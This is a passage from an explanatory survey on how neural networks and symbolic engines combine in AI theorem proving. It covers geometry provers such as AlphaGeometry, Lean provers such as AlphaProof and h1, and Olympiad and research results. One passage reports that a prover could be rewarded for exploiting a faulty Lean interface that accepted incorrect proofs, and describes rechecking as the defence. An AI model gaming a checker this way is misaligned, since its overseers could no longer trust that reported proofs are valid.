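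Zhang and colleagues found a clearer effect of length in puzzles about directions, such as working out where A is from C when A is west of B and B is north of C. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68.6% on chains of three to 37.7% on chains of ten, while GPT-5 with medium reasoning fell less, from 89.1% to 81.4%. When GPT-4o passed the facts to a symbolic engine, its accuracy hardly changed with length, going from 88.2% to 86.3%.

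The engine is vulnerable to wrong facts, which can contradict right ones. In tests with deliberately corrupted graphs, contradictions disrupted the engine even when they were irrelevant to the question. Giving it one path at a time made it much more robust. On CLUTRR, with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, the method that separates the paths scored 65.4%, while an older method that sends the engine all the facts scored 2.3%.

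More reasoning does not always help either. *PBEBench* (2025) ran open models on CLUTRR, and both versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss did best at medium reasoning effort. At higher effort they more often failed to finish their chain of thought, and so gave no answer. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (2025) tested problems that require several paths, each of which only narrows down the possible answers, and concluded that the models reason about them only shallowly. All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so GPT-5's 73.2% is a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026, which have improved greatly at long arithmetic calculations.

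### Why the provers stayed small

Neural provers achieved much of what their designers wanted. They learned usable rules from databases of about 1,000 to more than 90,000 facts, and on CLUTRR the conditional prover applied its rules to chains more than twice as long as any in training. Their explanations are also unusually reliable accounts of what the system did. Dhayalkar warns in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* that a network can output a logical explanation that played no part in its decision. This cannot happen in a neural prover, because it calculates the score from the proof. However, the named relations in a learned rule are only the nearest labels for its vectors.

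Scale was the first obstacle. Even with the greedy search, the databases in these experiments were tiny compared with the full Freebase, which has over 637 million facts. Das and colleagues still describe conditional provers as too computationally demanding for many applications. Dhayalkar lists scaling beyond small tasks and restricted logics as an open problem for neural-symbolic methods in general.

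The provers also needed clean input. The greedy prover could treat simple sentence patterns, such as "X is a neighbouring state to Z", as relations, but someone first had to identify the two names in each sentence. For the conditional prover, Minervini and colleagues left CLUTRR's free-form stories to future work. A language model can now extract the facts from text and pass them to an ordinary symbolic engine, which needs no training and applies its rules exactly. A trainable prover is still useful where nobody knows the rules, but the rules for family relations are known. A person can write them down, and GPT-5 has already learned most of them.

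For mathematics, the most important limitation of these provers is their restricted logic. It has no functions, so they cannot build a new object such as x + 1 from x. The kinship database, with 26 relations and 104 names, allows only 26 × 104 × 104 = 281,216 possible statements, and every proof uses only these. Proofs about whole numbers or polynomials, however, constantly create new expressions. Rocktäschel and Riedel hoped to add functions and then try mathematical theorems, but the systems that went on to prove such theorems mostly kept the rules outside the network, for example by having a transformer write proofs for a proof checker.

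## In geometry provers, does the network or the deduction engine solve the problems?

Many geometry proofs need a point or line that the problem doesn't mention, but the neural provers of the previous section could not introduce new objects. In AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, a transformer proposes new points and a deduction engine derives facts about the existing ones. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the two parts separately in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, so we can estimate how much each contributes.

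### Adding a point

The deduction engine starts from the facts in the problem and applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". It also writes each angle as the difference between the directions of two lines, so a statement that two angles are equal becomes a linear equation. Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear too, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The engine alternates between applying rules and solving all these equations together until neither produces anything new, which usually takes seconds and at most a few minutes.

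If the goal is still unproved, the transformer takes the problem as input and outputs one construction, such as the midpoint of a side. The deduction engine runs again with the construction added to the diagram, and this repeats until the engine proves the goal or the system reaches its limit.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a triangle in which AB = AC. The goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. In their example the engine gets nowhere with A, B and C alone, and the transformer adds D, the midpoint of BC. Written out in full, the proof is:

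| Step | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Problem | AB = AC |
| 2 | Transformer | D is the midpoint of BC |
| 3 | Engine | BD = DC |
| 4 | Engine | Triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so they are congruent |
| 5 | Engine | Angle ABD = angle ACD |
| 6 | Engine | D lies on BC, so angle ABC = angle ACB |

As with the guided algebra systems, a bad suggestion only wastes time, so the transformer's suggestions don't all have to be right. Its beam search keeps up to 512 partial lists of constructions, tries 32 continuations of each, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

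### Training data from random diagrams

Few human geometry proofs are machine-readable, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. A program produced nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, and the deduction engine derived everything it could from each. For every derived fact, a traceback program then identified the starting facts and steps the proof needed.

Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle with AB = AC and the midpoint D of BC. The engine derives that the angles at B and C are equal, and the traceback shows that the proof uses D. But D isn't needed to define the triangle or state the conclusion, so the program removes D from the problem and makes constructing it the first step of the solution. Like Lample and Charton's backward generation of integrals, this method produces a hard problem from an answer that was easy to generate.

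The researchers used 100,000 processors for 72 hours to generate 100 million different theorems with proofs, of which 9 million needed an added point. None of the test problems was among the theorems. The researchers trained a transformer with 151 million parameters from random weights, first on all the proofs and then on the 9 million with an added point. They used no human proofs in training, although people had written the engine's rules and the list of allowed constructions.

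### The parts tested separately

The test set has 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for school students, set between 2000 and 2022. Trinh and colleagues ran all these systems on it:

| System | Solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine, rules only | 7 |
| Engine, rules and algebra | 14 |
| Engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
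| Engine with hand-written hints for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry without training on all the proofs | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the extra training on added points | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The deduction engine solved 14 of the 25 problems without the transformer, which added the other 11. In its place, hand-written hints added only 4, even with 250 parallel processes running for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing, and GPT-4's suggestions added 1. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence about the language models of late 2026.

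The version that dropped to 21 was trained only on proofs with added points, not on the much larger number of proofs that the engine can complete by itself. The engine does the deduction in any case, but learning what the engine can deduce seems to help the transformer choose points that the engine can use.

AlphaGeometry also solved 21 problems when the researchers trained it on a fifth of the data, and the same number when they instead cut the partial lists kept during the search from 512 to 8. On an easier set of 231 problems, the deduction engine with hand-written hints came much closer to AlphaGeometry, solving 92.2% against 98.7%.

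One of the 25 proofs is wrong. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that a step in the proof for the first problem of 2020 assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They suspect a programming mistake and count AlphaGeometry's score as 24. The engine's correctness depends on its designers, and an error in its code can make a proof invalid.

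### Algebra without added points

The table leaves out Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978 and which uses neither learning nor added points. It gives every point coordinates and turns the problem into polynomial equations. For the triangle above, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC then becomes h = 0, where h = 2cx − c². The angles at B and C are equal if y/x = y/(c − x), which becomes g = 0, where g = cy − 2xy. To find out whether the assumption forces the conclusion, the method multiplies g by 2c, the coefficient of x in h, and divides by h:

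2c · g = −2y · h + 0

The remainder is 0, so g must be 0 whenever h is 0 and c is not. The condition on c excludes only the case where B and C are the same point. In larger problems, the method first rearranges the assumptions so that each one brings in one new coordinate, and then divides the conclusion by each of them in turn. A final remainder of 0 proves the theorem.

In principle, this method can settle any geometry problem whose assumptions and conclusion are equations. But the polynomials can become enormous, and the result explains little to a human reader. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives these as the main reasons the method is not more widely used.

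Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, with up to 48 hours for each. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, translated the problems by hand for another program and solved 15 on a laptop, 14 of them in less than five seconds each. The program could not express four of the problems, so it solved 15 of the 26 it could attempt.

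The method also solved different problems from the engine. Together they solved 21, three more than the engine with hand-written hints. This cut AlphaGeometry's lead over purely symbolic methods from seven problems to four. Two of the 15 problems the method solved were ones AlphaGeometry had missed, so running the method alongside AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27. Sinha and colleagues thought that traditional methods might eventually overtake AlphaGeometry.

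### Random points and simple rules

The next year, Duan and colleagues replaced the transformer with a program that adds up to six random constructions when their engine gets stuck. The engine then tries again. The system solved 25 of the 30 problems, with a limit of an hour and a half on a 64-core machine and no graphics processor. AlphaGeometry's original run had shared 10,000 processors across the problems.

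The full system, HAGeo, gives preference to points in special positions. A program calculates the coordinates of the diagram and searches for such points, for example a midpoint that lies on an existing circle or a place where three lines meet. It picks one of these points at random, updates the diagram and searches again. With up to 4,096 attempts per problem, HAGeo solved 28, and a former IMO gold medallist checked the proofs by hand.

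Random points solved more problems than the 18 solved with hand-written hints, but the engine was also different. It ran 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, averaging 1.75 seconds instead of 42.77, and could handle two names for the same point. Without any added points, it solved 15 problems, about as many as AlphaGeometry's engine, so the speed helped mainly by letting the system try more points.

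Since 30 problems make a small test, Duan and colleagues also collected 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics platform. Random points and HAGeo each had 2,048 attempts:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
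| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

AlphaGeometry's column is not a fair test of its transformer. To fit the same machine and time limit, the researchers kept only 16 partial lists instead of 512. They also ran the transformer only with AlphaGeometry's own slow deduction engine, not with their fast one.

The other two columns share an engine and a number of attempts, so the 59-problem difference between them comes from the choice of points. Raising the number of random attempts to 8,192 solved only 14 more problems, so choosing points well helped far more than adding attempts.

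### AlphaGeometry 2

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) kept the transformer and also improved the rest of the system. AlphaGeometry's original language could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The new language can express 88% because it also allows moving points and linear equations between angles or lengths.

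The new engine is over 300 times faster. On 25 problems that it cannot solve without added points, the average time to derive everything it can fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds. It can also prove that two points coincide, which allows a trick that people often use. To show that the intersection X of two lines lies on a circle, the transformer can add a point X′ where the first line meets the circle. If the engine then proves that X′ lies on the second line, X and X′ must be the same point.

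The new transformers use the architecture of Gemini, Google's general language model, and were trained on about 300 million generated theorems. Before proposing a point, they also receive lists of facts: those the engine has proved, those it could prove if the goal were true, and those that merely hold in the diagram. Several transformers search at once, and the searches share the facts the engine proves.

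The test set grew to 50 problems, covering all the IMO geometry from those 25 years. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 and the original system solved 27. An average gold medallist would solve 40.9, by a rough conversion of contest marks. The new deduction engine alone solved only 16, compared with 14 for the old one.

Another of the paper's results helps separate what the transformer learned from what the search and the engine would have achieved with almost any reasonable points. The engine alone solved 16 problems. With a single search, one transformer solved 27 after only 250 training steps and 38 after full training, so half of the 22-problem improvement over the engine was present after 250 steps. This fits the success of random points, although even 250 steps, with 256 examples in each, can teach a network something about useful constructions.

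The transformer's most probable suggestion is also rarely enough. Of 26 problems that needed added points, the system solved 2 using only that suggestion, and 9 using 32 suggestions but no further search. The transformer could not write complete proofs without the engine, though most of its individual steps seemed correct. One good added point may be enough, as it was for the geometry problem of the 2024 IMO, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved within 30 seconds.

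TongGeometry, built by Zhang and colleagues, takes a similar approach. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, its engine alone solved 18 of the original 30 problems, while the full system and AlphaGeometry 2 each solved all 30. The journal version of the TongGeometry paper, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026), reports that the system needs only consumer-grade hardware.

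### A general language model as the guide

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, started from InternThinker-32B, a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At each step, their system, InternGeometry, writes its reasoning in ordinary language. It then either adds a point or states an intermediate claim for the engine to prove, and reads the result before continuing. An attempt can last 200 steps, and each problem gets up to 256 attempts.

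InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2 and one more than SeedGeometry, another specialised system. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that it needed only 13,000 training examples. That figure excludes everything InternThinker had learned beforehand, which may include published solutions to old IMO problems. However, InternGeometry also solved the 2025 geometry problem.

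It also took a lot of compute to run. An attempt used about 90,000 tokens on average, so 256 attempts at one problem would use about 23 million, with a model roughly ten times the size of AlphaGeometry 2's largest reported transformer. Zhao and colleagues argue that AlphaGeometry 2 ran its engine more often in total, but they had to estimate this from the published settings.

General reasoning ability was also not enough. After initial training on 7,000 problems with solutions, the model solved 22 of the 50. The rest of the gain came from reinforcement learning on 6,000 generated problems, whose difficulty rose whenever the model succeeded more than half the time. Training only on easy problems gave a score of 29, and training only on hard ones gave 24.

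When Zhao and colleagues let the model add points but not propose claims, the score fell from 44 to 35. It fell to 23 when they also removed the written reasoning. In AlphaGeometry, the engine derives every consequence it can, and the transformer has no part in the deduction. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the language model also plans some of the proof by proposing claims, which the engine still has to prove. The engine's output gives the model information about the diagram before it chooses another point.

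The six problems that InternGeometry missed are the same six that AlphaGeometry 2's language could not express. One requires proving that two angles add up to less than 90°, and another concerns a line that separates any number of scattered points. On this test set, the language is now the main limit, and a better source of auxiliary points would not help.

### Why geometry may be a special case

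In all the systems that add points, the deduction engine supplies the proof. Specialised transformers, a general language model, simple rules and random choice have all worked as sources of points. One reason may be that a problem often has several useful points to add. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports that the points its language model proposes often differ from AlphaGeometry's and are sometimes fewer. Many olympiad problems can therefore be solved without a network, but a good way of choosing points becomes important as the problems get harder.

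Geometry suits deduction engines unusually well. A fixed set of points allows only a limited number of simple statements, so the engine can derive everything within its reach in seconds. A program can also draw the diagram and discard statements that are visibly false. When the problem can be stated entirely in equations, Wu's method can in principle settle it without a search for auxiliary points. No comparable method exists for mathematics in general, because no algorithm can decide every statement even about whole numbers.

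These advantages depend on a narrow language. The original AlphaGeometry could express only nine kinds of statement, such as two lengths being equal or four points lying on a circle. AlphaGeometry 2 still cannot express inequalities, solid geometry or problems with a variable number of points. Lean can express far more, but at the time its library lacked much of what contest geometry needs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* gives this gap as the reason for using AlphaGeometry 2 on the 2024 problem.

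A person or a model also has to translate each problem into the engine's language, and a correct proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't solve the original. Gemini translated 33 of the 44 IMO problems that AlphaGeometry 2's language can express. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to build their collection, the automatic translation had a conclusion that held in the diagram for fewer than 20% of the problems, and people had to correct many of the others. *NL2AGBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this translation.

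Trinh and colleagues list four things their method would need to work in another field: a formal way to describe its objects, a generator of random starting facts, a fast engine and a traceback program. They note that combinatorics is still weak on the first two. The added object is also likely to be harder to find in other fields. In geometry it is usually a midpoint, a reflection or an intersection, so a random choice has a reasonable chance of being useful. Elsewhere it may be a new function, an auxiliary theorem or a definition, with no short list to pick from.

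## Do general models prove theorems better with a formal language or without one?

In geometry, the deduction engine supplies the steps of the proof. A network that works in Lean has to supply the steps itself, and Lean only checks them. A general model can instead write its proof in ordinary language for someone else to read and judge.

### A proof in Lean

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, use a very small theorem as an example: if b = 0, then a − b = a. Here it is in Lean with a two-line proof:

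```
example (a b : ℕ) (h : b = 0) : a - b = a := by
  subst h
  rfl
```

The top line introduces two whole numbers, names the assumption h, and states the claim after the last colon. The goal is what remains to be proved, and a tactic is an instruction that changes the goal. The tactic "subst h" uses the assumption to replace b with 0, which leaves the goal a − 0 = a. The tactic "rfl" proves an equation whose two sides are the same by definition, as these are. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. Without the "subst" line, "rfl" would fail and Lean would report an error. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof.

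A tactic can also split a goal into several. To prove that nm = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, one can consider separately whether each number is zero, which gives four goals. A search can usually work on such goals independently, but sometimes they are linked. One way to prove 2 ≤ 5 is to find a number m with 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5, and the choice of m in one goal affects whether the other is true.

### From GPT-f to AlphaProof

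In most early neural provers, the transformer read the current goals and proposed several tactics. The checker ran each one, rejected those that failed and returned the new goals for the rest. The loop continued until some sequence of tactics left no goals. Every proof found this way supplied new training examples, which paired goals with tactics that worked, and the retrained network could then attempt harder theorems.

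In 2020, Polu and Sutskever introduced GPT-f, which applied a transformer to this kind of search in Metamath, an older proof language. Kripner and Straka trace the approach back to Holophrasm, a 2016 system with a recurrent network. In 2022, Lample and other researchers at Meta built HyperTree Proof Search, which explores separate goals independently and also works in an earlier version of Lean.

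Other provers write a whole proof at once and learn only from whether the checker accepts it. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) samples a group of proofs for each theorem, checks them in Lean, and rewards each one relative to the others, much as Simonds and Yoshiyama did with integrals. It trained on theorems that the model had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts, so that there were both successes and failures to compare.

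### How AlphaProof searches and learns

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. It adapts AlphaZero, the company's program for chess, shogi and Go, to proofs in Lean. Chen and Jiang (2026) describe its parts in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*.

A position in this "game" is a list of goals with their assumptions, and a move is a tactic. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal, only the longest branch counts. For example, a split into branches that need 3 and 7 more steps subtracts 8 points, 1 for the split and 7 for the longer branch.

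One transformer both proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. The search uses these outputs to decide which tactic to explore next. AlphaZero's rule, of which AlphaProof uses a variant, picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the current state, a is a tactic, Q is the average result so far of exploring a, and π is the probability that the network gives a. N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts attempts at a from that state, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose Q runs from 0 to 1, c is 1 and the search has visited the state 16 times. A tactic with Q = 0.5 and π = 0.6 that the search has tried 11 times scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A second tactic with Q = 0.4 and π = 0.3 that it has tried once scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, so the search tries the second tactic next.

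When the search reaches a new state, Lean runs the proposed tactics, and the network's estimate of the remaining steps updates the averages along the path. When a tactic produces several goals, the proof needs all of them, so the search starts with the one that looks hardest.

The network first learned from code and mathematical text, then from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. There were too few of these proofs for the reinforcement learning that followed, so a version of Gemini translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. The translations did not have to be faithful, because even a mistranslated problem is a definite statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Training concentrated on problems that AlphaProof had never solved or had solved only sometimes.

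For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also trains during the test. A language model writes many variants of the problem, for example by dropping an assumption or generalising the claim. AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original, sometimes for days, and each proof it finds improves the network for the next attempt.

Kripner and Straka estimate that all this takes 100,000 days on a single Google TPU chip for the translation, 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning and 500 for each test problem. Their own open system follows the same search method with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing. It proves 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of contest and undergraduate problems, but does not reach Olympiad level.

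### Three Olympiads

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, two in algebra and one in number theory, including the contest's hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), their combined score was 28 of 42, one point below a gold medal. People translated the problems into formal language beforehand. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others, whereas contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours each.

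A year later, general models did better in ordinary language. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and scored 35. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score.

In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, announced that their systems had earned full marks, which only 7 of the 666 human contestants achieved. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, had to meet a deadline and could not give their systems any human help. RedNote describes its system as a large language model, but the article does not state whether either system used Lean.

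The method is known for another result on the same problems. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a general OpenAI model, access to Lean, and it proved all six. They started from formal statements published by the company Axiom Math.

| Year | System | Proofs written in | Time | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal languages | Minutes to three days | Exact programs, then two mathematicians | 28 of 42 |
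| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Ordinary language | Contest limits | Former medallists | 35 of 42 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Ordinary language | Contest limits | IMO | 35 of 42 |
| 2026 | Huawei's and RedNote's systems | Not stated | A deadline after the contest | IMO | 42 of 42 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol with Lean | Lean | No contest clock | Lean | All six proved |

Andrew Lampinen, a DeepMind researcher, sees the change from 2024 to 2025 as evidence against building formal structure into the system. In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, he argues that performance improved because the model no longer had to reason in strictly verifiable steps, and adds that the proofs stayed fairly readable.

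Two of the differences between the years strengthen his case, because AlphaProof scored lower despite having human translators and far more time. The Olympiad's grading probably did not lower its score, since AlphaProof received full marks for every problem it solved.

But the 2025 systems also used newer, more general language models and faced different problems. The 2024 systems lost 14 points, all on two combinatorics problems, so the mix of topics matters a lot in a six-problem test. The computing power used is also hard to compare, because OpenAI and Google did not publish figures for 2025 like those for AlphaProof. The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* points out that the 2025 models may have used verifiers during training, even if they used none while solving the problems.

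Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, is a counterexample from the 2025 contest, where it reached gold-medal level using the formal language Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as combining a trained proof search with reasoning in ordinary language. A system could therefore use a formal language and still reach gold-medal level, as long as it could also reason outside that language.

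### General models in Lean

Specialised Lean provers improved quickly in 2025. On the miniF2F benchmark, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 88.1% of the problems and Seed-Prover proved 99.6%. BFS-Prover-V2 proved 86.1% by itself and 95.1% when the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro planned its proofs. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard contest for undergraduates, while AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each proved all 12.

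By 2026, general models no longer needed a specialised prover. Moalla and colleagues built h1, a simple program that connects a general model to Lean. The model reasons, edits a proof file and receives Lean's errors and remaining goals after every edit. It can also search Mathlib or test a fragment. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement and rejects it if it contains unfinished steps or added assumptions. If the proof fails, a language model summarises the progress and the mistakes, and work continues from that summary. One successful attempt took 95 hours, and another produced 1,123 summaries.

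The table gives results on 100 research conjectures with known solutions and on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Leanstral 1.5 is a model that the French company Mistral built for Lean. The DeepMind prover agent is a newer system than AlphaProof.

| System | Solved conjectures | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 50 | – |
| DeepMind prover agent | 66 | – |
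| Leanstral 1.5 | – | 34 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64 | 43 |
| h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 | 81 |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 | 90 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with public weights, matched AlphaProof's 50 conjectures for less than $0.30 per problem. With GPT-5.5, h1 also proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from past Putnam contests. Moalla and colleagues consider the other two unsolvable. *Eureka* (2026), a free public proving service, reached the same score with another DeepSeek model and no training specifically for Lean.

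In these comparisons, the simpler methods also used better models, but some tests held the model fixed. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 proved 598 PutnamBench problems in one attempt. Goedel-Architect, which divides a theorem into lemmas and assigns them to separate agents, proved 597 with the same model. It took four attempts, had help from proofs in ordinary language, and had a higher estimated cost. AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system for open problems, solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic loop between a model and Lean matched those nine solutions but cost more on the hardest problems.

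Moalla and colleagues present their results as an instance of Sutton's bitter lesson. The specialised prover and the designer's plan for the search became unnecessary, but the exact checker, Lean, was still used, and results depended on how well the model was connected to it. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an older loop but overtook it in h1 at the same budget, because h1 used Lean and stored context more efficiently.

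Lampinen's comparison therefore combines two changes, from a specialised prover to a general model and from Lean to ordinary language. The 2026 results support switching to a general model and show that a system can do so while keeping Lean. They also suggest that AlphaProof's format was restrictive because every move had to be a Lean tactic, whereas a model in h1 can reason freely between edits. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar mixture in Kimina-Prover, whose reasoning alternates between ordinary language and pieces of Lean.

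Having to write the final proof in Lean still makes theorems harder to prove. The 100 solved conjectures already had proofs in ordinary language, yet the best system could prove only 78 in Lean. h1 proved 14 of 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. Some of these failures may have occurred because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions and lemmas. None of these studies measured the added difficulty directly by giving the same model the same problems and budget with and without Lean and having experts grade the ordinary proofs.

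### The research results of 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions and take contestants a few hours. In 2026, language models also solved famous open problems, and the results came in very different forms.

The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model. It is a degree-7 map in three variables that has a constant determinant but sends different points to the same place. Anyone can check both properties with an algebra program, and other researchers verified the example in the proof checker Isabelle within a day.

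This is strong evidence that a general model can find something that specialists had missed for decades. It is weaker evidence about long proofs, because the counterexample fits in a tweet and is easy to check. In August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models had used counterexamples to settle almost all of the most famous problems they had solved, though they could also prove difficult statements.

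Some counterexamples do need long arguments. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Its construction came from algebraic number theory, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. Lampinen emphasises that this model, like the one that found the Jacobian counterexample, was not designed specifically for mathematics. He acknowledges that the models may have written programs or used symbolic software.

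Later results more often came with a formal proof. Liu reports that OpenAI released Lean versions of all ten results it announced on 1 August, including the first non-sofic group, which group theorists had sought for years. In November, according to Liu, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as a Lean formalisation, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note and no conventional paper. The same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. They included about 600,000 lines of Lean, which did not cover the numerical part of the proof.

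A proof that has a Lean version may have been found without Lean. Another August result, which gives the six-dimensional sphere a complex structure, first appeared as a 108-page manuscript written by Claude under Alpöge's direction. Boris Alexeev formalised it afterwards. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that does this kind of translation. The system formalised seven theorems from two research papers, one of which presents a proof that a DeepMind agent had found in ordinary language.

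### Reward, guide and final test

A system can therefore use a checker to reward proofs during training, guide the search for a proof, or test the finished proof. The systems differ in which of these they do.

| System | Reward in training | Guide during search | Test of the finished proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Lean | Lean | Lean |
| Leanabell-Prover | Lean | None | Lean |
| General model in h1 | Developer's training, not disclosed | Lean | Lean |
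| OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model | Not disclosed | None reported | Human graders |
| Jacobian counterexample | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Isabelle |

Lampinen's argument is mainly about the search for a proof, which he says depends on intuition and pattern recognition. He accepts symbolic systems as tools for learning and verification. The 2025 Olympiad results partly support him, because they show that a model can write excellent proofs without running a checker. The h1 results show that such a model still benefits from a checker's feedback, at least when it has to produce a formal proof.

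A checker helps training mainly because it can judge millions of proofs without a person. Google DeepMind gives this as the reason for working in Lean, since a model trained on ordinary text can produce plausible but incorrect steps. AlphaProof improved by learning from its own verified proofs, which shows that the method works. Whether the method is necessary is unclear, because the developers of the general models have not disclosed how they trained them.

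There is better evidence that a final test is needed. *LeanMarathon* reports that in DeepMind's search through open Erdős problems, experts graded 200 candidate solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". Experts can also disagree. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research. A majority of the assessors, but not necessarily all, accepted a DeepMind agent's solutions to six of them.

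In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking system his group helped build, found mistakes that OpenAI's model had overlooked in 11 of these manuscripts. OSVerify checks proofs written in ordinary language, using one agent to propose errors and another to try to confirm them. It also found an error in a number theory manuscript after three other AI systems had found none in 12 rounds of review. This makes it useful for finding errors, but the same example shows why a proof isn't established as correct when a language model finds no errors in it.

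### What the checker takes on trust

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, so mistranslation is as much of a risk as in geometry. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for whole numbers of the type ℕ, so a careless translation can turn a false claim into a true one or the reverse.

Moalla and colleagues found such errors in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems in Lean. Its version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago, lacked an assumption, and h1 produced a short, valid disproof of the statement as written. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations with an added force came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and critics similarly questioned whether the formal statement captured the intended problem.

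The software around the kernel can fail too. Kripner and Straka's prover produced 12 incorrect proofs that their original interface to Lean accepted, because the interface did not send every step to the kernel. Lean rejected the example proof they give when they ran it as an ordinary file. A prover trained on such an interface would earn rewards for exploiting the fault, so they now recheck every successful proof outside the interface.

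Stating a problem precisely enough to formalize it can be difficult. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument in ordinary language and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. The problem as posted online was vague, so choosing which version to prove required a judgement about what Erdős had meant. Lean could confirm only that the proof was correct for the version Aristotle received.

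## If a transformer calls a calculator, is it a hybrid?

When GPT-5.6 Sol writes a proof in Lean, a general transformer finds the argument and an exact program checks it. Marcus sees such systems as a success for neural-symbolic AI, while Lampinen sees them as a success for neural networks. They disagree partly about what to call these systems and partly about what the systems will be able to do.

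### Two accounts of the same systems

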